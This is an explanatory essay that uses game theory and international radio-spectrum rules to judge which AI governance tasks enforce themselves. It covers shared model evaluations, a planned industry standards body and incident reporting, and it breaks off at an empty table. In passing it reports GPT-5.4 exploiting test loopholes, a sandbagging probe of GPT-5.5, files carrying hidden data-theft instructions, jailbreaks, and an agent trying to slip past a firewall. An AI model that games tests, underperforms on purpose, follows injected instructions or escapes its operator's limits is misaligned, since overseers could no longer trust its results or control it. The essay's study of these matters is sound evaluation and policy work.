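# AI governance tasks with self-enforcing incentives

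## What makes a rule enforce itself, and why are radio frequencies the example?

AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, treaties and company promises that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it has to work across borders, where no authority can make governments keep their word. Countries join treaties voluntarily and can leave them, so a treaty has to give its members reasons of their own to stick to it, as Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). Something similar is true of companies that make voluntary commitments.

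A rule is self-enforcing when each party does best by following it as long as the others do, even if nobody punishes breaches. Radio frequencies are the usual example. A station that broadcasts on another station's frequency drowns out both broadcasts, and countries mostly keep to the frequencies they have agreed on. A few tasks in AI governance might have the same property: common formats for testing AI models, incident reporting, standards for recording where a piece of content came from, registries, and conditions on the supply of chips and data centres. Whether they do depends on what a party would gain by breaking the rule. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple way to describe this.

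### Two stations and two channels

Suppose two stations, A and B, broadcast over the same area and have two channels available. If both pick the same channel, listeners hear noise and each station gets 0. If they pick different channels, listeners can hear both, but channel 1 reaches more people, so the station on channel 1 gets 4 and the other gets 2. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

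| | B on channel 1 | B on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A on channel 1** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **A on channel 2** | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A and B agree that A takes channel 1. A has no reason to move, since moving would cut its payoff from 4 to 0. If B moved to channel 1 while A stayed there, B's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. So neither gains by breaking the agreement on its own, even though B would prefer the opposite one, with B on channel 1. That agreement would be just as stable. This is a coordination game, in which parties gain by matching their choices to each other's, so that none gains by departing alone from an agreed choice.

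The stations only need to agree on a choice of frequencies. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, built a theory of international institutions around this point. Stein argued that when states only have to coordinate, a convention is enough and nobody has to watch for cheating. Other such conventions are driving on the right and using English between pilots and control towers that share no other language.

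Agreeing on a convention can still be hard. The fuller text, reprinted in Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), uses the example of two cars that reach a crossroads together. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, and neither wants to wait. A rule could let Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, so the same driver always wins, or it could give way to the car on the right, so each driver wins some of the time. Both rules prevent crashes and are stable once drivers expect them. A rule's stability therefore doesn't show that it is fair, and Stein calls the Cadillac type of rule "coordination for the powerful".

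Stein also wrote that a party leaving such an arrangement "hurts only itself". By the numbers above, this is a little too strong. If B moves onto channel 1, B loses 2 but A loses 4, so B can stay there and interfere until A gives up and moves to channel 2. B then gets 4 instead of 2. B loses 2 in each week of the fight and gains an extra 2 in each week after a victory, so it makes up the losses from a ten-week fight ten weeks after the fight ends. Stein allowed for this kind of defection and pointed out that it is never secret. Unlike an ordinary cheat, who hopes that nobody notices, a station that wants a better channel has to be heard interfering.

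### When breaking the rule pays

Many rules have quite different payoffs. For example, two countries that fish the same sea might agree to limit their catch. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one overfishes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both overfish, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone breaks it than if everyone complies. In an assurance game, by contrast, each party prefers to comply if it trusts the others to comply, and to break the rule if it doesn't. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. The table gives one party's payoffs in each game.

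| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 | 4 |
| It breaks the rule, the other complies | 4 | 3 |
| Both break the rule | 1 | 2 |
| It complies, the other breaks the rule | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 1 by overfishing whether the other country holds back (4 against 3) or overfishes too (1 against 0), so trusting the other country does not reduce the incentive to cheat. To remove that incentive, the two countries need to detect cheating and impose a penalty greater than 1. If they detect only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. Stein observed that agreements of this type tend to have elaborate rules and procedures for that reason. The American and Soviet arms limitation treaties had to define a violation, make sure that each side could see one, and lay down procedures for checking. The International Coffee Agreement,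 under which exporting countries shared out the market, needed similar provisions.

The assurance game sits between the other two. Mutual compliance is the best result for everyone and, once reached, is stable, because a party that breaks the rule alone drops from 4 to 3. Mutual breach is also stable, because a party that complies alone gets 0 instead of 2. If a party thinks the other will comply with probability *p*, complying is worth 4*p* on average and breaking the rule is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, so a party that is only 60 per cent confident that the other will comply will break the rule, even though both would prefer to keep it.

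Stein thought that parties in this position would reach the good outcome as long as each knew what the other wanted. That seems optimistic when a mistake would do serious harm. Even in Stein's own example, the extradition of criminals, some states hand over fugitives on an informal understanding that others will do the same, but others first insist on the assurance of a treaty. Inspection can also provide assurance, and in this position it can work without penalties, because a party that sees its partner complying already wants to comply.

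So an agreed choice is enough in a coordination game, a prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty, and an assurance game needs trust or some means of verification. Problems in world politics don't come sorted into these types. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating every failure of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, rejected sorting problems by game at all. Fearon argued that almost any agreement begins with a quarrel over terms, like the stations' quarrel over channel 1, and that most then face a temptation to cheat, as in the fishing case. Very few agreements largely enforce themselves, and Fearon's example was air traffic control guidelines.

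Fearon's model joins the two stages. Its main result is that when states expect to deal with each other for many years, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. The threat of future retaliation does more to keep them honest, but good terms are also worth more, so they hold out longer before signing. The station that fights for ten weeks to use channel 1 for ten years is making the same calculation.

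The labels are no easier to apply to AI. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) associates races to build more capable systems with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard-setting with coordination. Yet the researchers also had a language model review 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. It found 604 that involved real strategic interaction between several parties and matched each to about three games on average. They had told the model to be inclusive, which probably inflates the figure. Even so, categories like "incident reporting" and "chip supply" are too broad to have a single set of payoffs.

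The sensible response to Fearon is to look at single rules instead of whole agreements. The two fishing countries might adopt a common form for reporting their catch. Neither would have much reason to abandon the form, but both would still be tempted every season to exceed the limits written on it. Barrett described a related mixture, in which joining a treaty looks like a coordination game because every country prefers to be in if enough others are, while meeting the treaty's obligations remains a prisoner's dilemma.

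### How countries share the radio spectrum

Radio comes closer than most things to the example of A and B because of how signals physically behave. *The commons in the sky*, an article on the politics of spectrum and satellite orbits, explains that to communicate without interference, a user needs exclusive access to a frequency over the area the signal reaches. Signals cross borders, so countries have to agree on who transmits where.

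Governments coordinate their use of radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with more than 190 member states. *The global framework for managing the radio-frequency spectrum* (Rancy, 2020) describes the system from the perspective of the director of the ITU's radio bureau. Governments adopted the first international radio rules in 1906 and the first table dividing the spectrum between types of use in 1927. Today a world conference of about 3,200 delegates revises the Radio Regulations every four years. This treaty allocates bands to services such as broadcasting, mobile telephony or aviation, and often lets a country choose among several services for the same band.

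A government that assigns a frequency to a station can have the assignment recorded in an international register. According to the ITU, an assignment that conforms to the rules gains a right to international recognition, which means that other governments must take it into account when they make their own assignments. A government may run a station that does not conform only if the station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and claims no protection from them. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, reproduces the text of this rule in *Footnotes of RR & ECA* (2025).

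Inside each country, the system looks much less like a convention. ITU's *Spectrum management*, a guide for national regulators, describes how governments license transmitters, monitor the airwaves with fixed and mobile equipment, and trace the source of interference when someone complains. They can suspend or withdraw a licence, and national laws may provide for fines or imprisonment in the most serious cases. Some of the order on the airwaves therefore comes from ordinary policing, and the case for self-enforcement rests on relations between countries, where there are no police.

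High compliance between countries does not prove that rules enforce themselves, since the countries may have agreed only to rules that require little of them. Voluntary rules provide better evidence. The ITU publishes technical recommendations alongside the treaty, and many of them are not binding, yet Rancy reported that all operators apply them in practice. An official in that post may be inclined to take a generous view, but the reason given is persuasive. Equipment built to the common specification is cheaper, because manufacturers make it in larger numbers, and it works with everyone else's. In the late 1980s, second-generation mobile phones had no common standard, and two incompatible systems split the world market.

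Most of the disputes that do occur are like B's with A. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, found that countries' disputes over communications were about which of several workable arrangements to choose, with each country pressing for the one that suited it best. At the 2015 world conference, for example, eight countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, wanted the 28 GHz band studied for use by 5G phones, but the other members refused. Rancy wrote that the eight had to accept the decision and put their concerns on record. They had set aside large investments for the band, and the refusal made it less likely that the rest of the world would join them there, or at least delayed it.

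### Three ways the radio rules fail

The rules hold because a station that causes interference also suffers from it. Take that away and the incentive goes too.

Latecomers are one case. Suppose a third station, C, joins the original example when both channels are already taken. If C stays silent, it gets 0. If it broadcasts over one of the others, it also gets 0 at first, but the other station might give up and leave. The physics of interference is the same as before, but crowding has changed the incentives, and C has nothing to lose by broadcasting. Stein saw this happening by the end of the 1970s, when newly independent states found the best frequencies occupied. Countries that could not get on the air at all preferred interference to silence, and they pressed for planned shares of the spectrum in place of first come, first served.

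Interference can also run in only one direction. Wi-Fi devices share the 5 GHz band with weather radar, under standards meant to protect the radar. Rancy reported that half the devices do not comply and that the interference affects weather forecasts. The owner of a faulty router has no reason to notice, because the harm falls on somebody else, as with pollution. Regulators in the European Union, who check equipment only once it is on the market, have struggled to keep up.

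A rule about channels does not enforce itself against deliberate jamming, because the jammer wants the interference. Suppose B still earns 2 from its own programme on channel 2 but would value silencing A at 5. Moving to channel 1 now brings B 5 instead of 2, so an agreement about channels will not stop it. Something similar is happening around the Baltic Sea, where Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have complained for some time about interference with the satellite navigation that aircraft and ships rely on. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, a running record of such cases, shows that in July 2025 the board responsible for applying the Radio Regulations noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately, to protect its own infrastructure. According to de Selding's *Russia to international regulators*, Russia told the ITU that European states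 which use satellites for both civil and military purposes, notably in support of Ukraine, had forfeited the right to protest.

The board "strongly urged" Russia to stop, and was still urging it to at the board's first meeting of 2026. By then Latvia had received no answer to its reports, and mobile phone services in some areas were also affected. A similar dispute in the Middle East ended better. After talks with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, Israel undertook to transmit such signals only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. When the board next took up the case, it noted that it had received no further complaints. That success came from diplomacy, as nothing in the radio rules put a state at a disadvantage for jamming.

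### A test for other rules

These cases suggest three questions to put to any proposed rule, whether or not it has anything to do with radio.

1. Does a party lose by breaking the rule alone, before any punishment?
2. If not, does someone hold an excludable benefit, meaning one that members can withhold from those who do not comply, and have a reason to withhold it?
3. How many must join before joining pays?

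The words "before any punishment" matter because writers use "self-enforcing" in two senses. For the economist Lester Telser, an agreement is self-enforcing if fear of what others will do later makes everyone comply. Barrett's usage is similarly broad and covers treaties that members keep only because they expect a penalty. Stein meant the narrower sense, in which the loss is immediate and comes from the party's own act, not from anyone's response. The narrower sense is more useful here because the broader one counts a prisoner's dilemma with well-designed sanctions as self-enforcing, which obscures the hard part of the problem, getting someone to impose the sanctions.

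When breaking a rule does not itself hurt the rule-breaker, the threat of losing a benefit that other members can withhold may deter it instead. The radio register works partly like this. A station outside the rules cannot claim protection, and other governments lose nothing by denying it, since they need only ignore the station when they assign their own frequencies. But Barrett's central worry was that punishment usually hurts those who impose it, so larger threats are harder to believe. A country that bars a neighbour's goods loses the trade too, and a company that cuts off a customer loses the sale. The threat to withhold a benefit therefore works only if the holder would be better off carrying it out, or at least not much worse off, when the time comes.

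Many arrangements are worth little to their first members, so their success depends on how many others join. Suppose a common format costs 3 to adopt, and each other member who uses it adds 1 to its value. Joining loses 1 if two others are in and gains 1 if four are. Everyone therefore has reason to stay out until more than three others have joined, and the format can fail even though all would be glad of it once established. This is the assurance game with more players. A few large early members, or a government willing to pay the first adopters' costs, can determine whether the format succeeds.

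A burdensome duty can be attached to a benefit that the parties value. This is linkage, making a benefit in one matter depend on compliance in another, and some environmental treaties have done it with trade restrictions. Suppose membership of an arrangement is worth 10 to a party before subtracting the burden of any duties. Staying out is worth 6, perhaps because the party could make do alone or join a rival group. That 6 is its outside option. The party will stay as long as the burden of the duty is no more than 4, the value of membership minus the outside option. This maximum is called the burden limit.

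Only excludable benefits raise the limit. If the arrangement also makes the world safer, which is worth 20 to members and non-members alike, and would do so even without this party, the party's value inside rises to 30 and its outside option to 26, so the difference is still 4. A large shared benefit may be an excellent reason to have the arrangement and still give no single party a reason to contribute to it.

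The limit also differs between parties. A company with few alternatives might have an outside option of 2 and accept a burden of 8, while a powerful company that could do nearly as well alone might have an outside option of 9 and accept a burden of only 1. If the arrangement needs both companies and the duty burdens them equally, that burden can be no more than 1. This is likely to be a serious constraint in AI, because the developers and governments whose conduct matters most for safety will often have the best alternatives.

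Barrett argued that an agreement that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. This holds only if the other members find out about the cheating. A member that skips its duty keeps the full 10 while nobody notices, and falls to 6 if the others catch and expel it. With an even chance of detection, cheating is worth 8 on average, so the member will do its duty only if that lowers its payoff by 2 or less. The limit of 4 assumes that everyone can see whether a member has done its duty.

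## Do AI developers and governments gain from using the same tests?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for a model, with a way to grade the results. Some evaluations measure useful skills, such as programming, and others measure dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems. Developers test their own models before releasing them, and independent groups and government institutes also test some of them.

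Agreeing to "use the same tests" could mean three things. Testers could agree on a format for recording what they did, on which tests to run, or on a rule that developers must hold back any model that gets a certain result. The incentive to comply gets weaker in that order. A format is easy to adopt, and a tester who ignores it is worse off straight away. A shared test suits some developers better than others, and any developer can gain by cheating on it. A release rule can cost a developer months of sales, while most of the harm from breaking it would fall on other people.

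### What a result has to record

Suppose model A scores 95 per cent on a reasoning test when its developer adapts the setup to it, and 70 per cent on the standard setup. Model B, from a rival developer, scores 80 per cent on the standard setup. Comparing A's 95 with B's 80 puts A 15 points ahead, although A is 10 points behind on the standard setup. A buyer who saw only the 95 and the 80 could not tell that the setups differed.

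Engineers call such a setup a harness. It is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets the model retry after mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant parts of its earlier work. To measure the best a model can do, the playbook recommends using the strongest harness that a capable user would have. For comparing two models, it recommends choosing the harness in advance and keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. Model B's 80 should therefore be compared with model A's 70, though both of A's scores are valid.

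Many other details can change a score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that testers record the exact model version, the company that served it, the version of the test's code, the prompts, the settings and the scoring method, and keep full logs of what the model did. The company matters because two providers can run the same model with materially different abilities, for instance if one of them has compressed it.

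A model's measured success rate depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task on 30 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 83 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Either figure could appear in a report as "the success rate". A larger computing budget has a similar effect. OpenAI's playbook cites a test of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried.

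Test results also depend on grading. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

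### Why testers keep to a common format

A tester who records results in a private format is immediately worse off, even if no one imposes a penalty. Other people cannot easily rerun the test or combine its results with their own, and they cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from the method.

A common format can still fail if its first users gain nothing from it. Testing software largely avoids that problem because it is useful even to someone working alone. Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore, both send questions to models, handle errors and log the results. A tester who adopts either one no longer has to write that code and, as a by-product, gets records that others can read. METR moved its tests from the Vivaria framework to Inspect and then re-evaluated models under the new setup, though no rule required it to. This is only one example, but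 it is what one would expect in a coordination game.

The network's guidance recommends both Inspect and Moonshot, so its members have not settled on one. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that such choices get harder the longer people wait. Twenty countries agreed on telegraph standards in 1865, before incompatible systems were established. But standards set early may not suit later technology. The European Union designed the specifications of its 2007 INSPIRE directive for fixed sets of environmental data, and they clashed with the live sensors that came later.

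Formal standards bodies face the same risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are working on a standard for testing language models. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on one for AI risk management. James Gealy of SaferAI was helping to edit both in May 2026, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an analysis of how such standards apply to frontier AI, found that they are often abstract and that their makers update them too slowly. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

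Developers have an incentive to use a common format, but not necessarily to fill it in completely. A developer gains nothing from using an odd file type, but it may gain a good deal by leaving out the number of attempts. Some omissions are legitimate. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods while withholding material such as test questions on chemical and biological weapons. But a developer can use the same exception to hide an embarrassing detail. Full records will be the norm only if someone who matters to the developer rejects incomplete ones.

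### Governments that test together

Governments are the obvious candidates. The network that wrote the guidance began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on measurement.

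The network held joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and UK AISI described a third as building on both. The February test covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave translated prompts to two openly available models to see whether their safeguards worked as well outside English. A third model graded the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked its grades. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They failed most often against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

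Some of the differences may have come from the testing itself. Translated prompts sometimes kept English names, which made the test less effective, and graders occasionally judged the same prompt differently the second time. Japan and Australia therefore ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment, to see how much the environment alone affected the results.

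The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, had to decide what counted as a safe result. In some tasks, an agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to steal data. An agent that refused the whole task did no harm, but it failed the test because it should have ignored the instruction and finished the ordinary work. Another tester could reasonably have passed that agent. Unless both testers write down the same rule, their pass rates measure different things.

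These exercises were easy to agree on partly because little depended on them. Both teams wrote that the scores were not their main concern, and neither lists the United States, home to most of the leading developers, as a participant. The network's agreed guidance also covers how to measure a model but not how to interpret the results, so members have not agreed on what should follow from them.

Even so, some members had more say than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers in the language test but did not choose the models or the measures. Kenya had a larger part in the third exercise, writing ten tasks on fraud. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced that its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Stein and Fearon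 expected such bargaining over terms even where everyone wants an agreement.

Governments could go further and accept one another's results. If all ten members did so, a developer could take one test instead of ten, but each government would have to trust the others' testing. Suppose a government loses 2 units by repeating a test and 20 by letting in a dangerous model that its own test would have caught. It should accept a foreign result only if it thinks the chance of such a miss is below 10 per cent. A government that suspects another of testing its national champion leniently will repeat the test.

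Recognition still seems to be mostly a plan. The network's guidance does not commit any member to it, and in June 2026 OpenAI still described it as something national institutes could do once they had shared methods. But it would be a useful excludable benefit, because a government could refuse any result with an incomplete record and would then only have to run its own test. That would give developers a reason to fill in the whole form.

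### Who chooses the test, and who trains on it

Developers prefer tests on which their own models do well, much as both stations preferred channel 1. For example, in its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own agent software, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. This is reasonable, because many users rely on Codex and anyone can inspect the open-source version. But a rival whose model works best with other software might reasonably object.

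The radio comparison is weaker here, because a station can use only one channel at a time, while a developer can take ten tests and advertise the best score. Buyers can limit this selective reporting by treating a missing score on a common test as a bad sign. Suppose three developers would score 90, 60 and 30 on that test, and buyers know the three scores but not whose they are. If none of them publishes, buyers expect 60 from each, so the strongest publishes. Buyers then expect 45 from each of the other two, so the middle one publishes as well, and only the weakest has nothing to gain from publishing.

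Developers face commercial pressure to use shared tests of useful skills. That pressure is much weaker for tests of dangerous skills, because few customers will pay more for a model that is less able to design viruses. A developer that skips such a test may lose no sales, so developers need another incentive to use a shared safety test.

Developers can also cheat on a public test by training their models on the questions. Suppose two developers share a market worth 10 equally when both are honest. Training on the questions costs 1, and if only one developer does it, its higher score takes 3 from the other's share. The developer that cheats then gets 7 instead of 5. If the other developer is already cheating, a developer gets 4 by cheating too and 2 by staying honest. So both cheat and end up with 4, and buyers learn nothing from the scores. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the incentive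 to cheat grows as a test becomes more widely used, because a good score is then worth more. A model may also pick up the questions by accident, from copies on the internet, so a suspicious score does not prove that its developer cheated on purpose.

Keeping the questions secret removes most of the opportunity, and both OpenAI and the network recommend private tests. But someone whom every developer trusts then has to hold the questions. Replacing the questions regularly also helps, but it makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's. Unlike a file format, which can work without an institution, either remedy needs one.

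### Who holds back a release

Attaching consequences to a test changes which score a developer wants. On a reasoning test, model A's developer would advertise the 95 per cent. If the test instead measured skill at attacking power grids, and a score above 80 blocked a model's release, the developer would prefer the 70, and could get it honestly by using the standard setup. A release rule therefore has to specify the harness and the budget as well as the score, and developers and governments will have reason to dispute each of them.

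The models themselves may also make testing harder. Apollo, an independent evaluator, told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, so the result is less reassuring.

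Developers can still be tempted to break a well-drafted rule. Suppose two developers each have a model that fails the agreed test, and repairs would take three months. Neither loses customers to the other if both wait, but a developer that waits alone does. If the gain from releasing first is large enough, the developers face the same prisoner's dilemma as the fishing countries. Developers that are more afraid of the consequences of an early release might instead be in an assurance game, in which each waits as long as it trusts the other to wait. Announcing a threshold is not enough in either case, because much of the harm from an early release falls on people outside the agreement.

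So far, companies have mostly set their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. Sixteen had agreed in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more had joined since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

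Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has followed its own policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. That slightly overstates the problem, since the British and American institutes have tested OpenAI's models. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers decide anew for each release who gets access.

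### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an institution to choose the tests for AI models. He published the proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The institution would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and in time write private ones that developers could not train on.

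The model for this was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is an unusual form of self-regulation because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. If a broker's business is worth 10 inside FINRA and nothing outside, the broker will accept any burden up to 10. A developer that leaves a voluntary AI body keeps its models and customers, so if its business is worth 10 inside and 9 outside, it will accept a burden of no more than 1.

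Hassabis's second stage would have provided the legal requirement. Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, wanted it sooner. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that he called for a federal agency with the power to block releases from the first day. The White House considered a body on the FINRA model and drafted an executive order. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to Li Jia (李佳) in the Chinese financial press article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

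OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments.

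The latest detailed accounts, from late September, leave the most important matters open. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies had not said what enforcement powers the body would have. Li added that they had not decided who could join, whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The companies did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments.

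Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez runs a competitor, which is a reason for some scepticism, but his complaint has substance because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could write stable and useful rules that favour themselves, as Stein's Cadillac drivers might. The Council on Foreign Relations compared industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms they rated. It also doubted that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily accept such a body's judgements.

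The three companies could still benefit from the parts of the plan that resemble a technical convention. Common formats would save each of them work, and a shared pool of certified auditors might make their results more credible to customers and governments. But a member told to delay a valuable model could leave and keep selling in the same market, because the companies' plan omits the legal requirement that Hassabis had proposed for the second stage.

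## Do those who report AI incidents gain from reporting?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. When one developer has an incident, others want the details because their own systems may have the same fault. A reporting system needs people to agree on what a report should contain, and it needs whoever knows about an incident to file one. Agreeing on the contents is a coordination game, much like agreeing on a format for test results. Filing is different because the developer that files already knows what went wrong, so it bears the burden of reporting while others get most of the benefit.

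### Agreeing on a form

Without a common form, a developer may have to report the same incident several times in different ways. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by the American consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes utilities that may owe reports on a single cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. An AI developer could face the same problem with California, New York and the European Union. The reports would also be less useful to readers, because nobody can sensibly add up the agencies' totals if one counts every chatbot falsehood and another counts only injuries.

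The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It lists 29 details that a report can include, such as what happened, whom it harmed and what the AI system was for. Only some are mandatory, so countries can collect the same core details and still add whatever their own laws require.

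The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, draws largely on news reports and official statements, so those responsible for an incident don't have to report themselves. Its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Recent entries include police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, and an AI note-taker that wrongly recorded an Australian patient as a user of illegal drugs. A catalogue like this can collect harms that are already public, but it is much less likely to pick up what happens in a developer's own tests.

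In October 2026, three American agencies published guidance on those cases: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

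The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, either on the task or to preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. Actions an agent takes because an outsider tricked it with hidden instructions do not count, because the agencies treat them as instructed. A near miss is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one.

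Suppose a developer tells an agent to attack a practice server. If the agent breaks into a real company's server instead, that is a control incident. If engineers discover in time that someone connected the practice server to the internet by mistake, that is a near miss. If the agent tries to get out and a firewall blocks it, the case is harder to classify, since the attempt may already have broken an implied limit. Two honest developers could count it differently, so a common reporting form is of little use until they agree on how to classify such cases.

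No standards for AI incidents exist yet, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). More than 400 people attended a federal workshop on them in May 2026, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the results in November, still listed the sharing of incident information as future work. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also write reporting rules. New York's law lets the state accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. If it does, a developer could satisfy both governments with one report.

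### Why a developer might keep quiet

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a mountaintop in Virginia. The crew told the airline, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

United's pilots were willing to report incidents to their employer, but an AI developer has more to fear from reporting them publicly. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details can help prevent the next incident, but they also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company.

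Suppose two developers, A and B, have each had an incident. A report adds 5 to the payoff of the developer that reads it and subtracts 3 from the payoff of the developer that files it, which learns nothing new from its own report. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A stays silent** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

A and B are each better off by 3 if they stay silent, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the fishing countries faced. The incentive to stay silent may be even stronger between close competitors, since a developer that helps a rival fix its product could lose customers to that rival.

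### What the law requires

A law can change these payoffs by penalizing companies that don't report incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies manage their own risks but requires them to disclose more about how they do it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to produce evidence for later policies. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and amended it the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

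| Place | In force | Main deadline for a report | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
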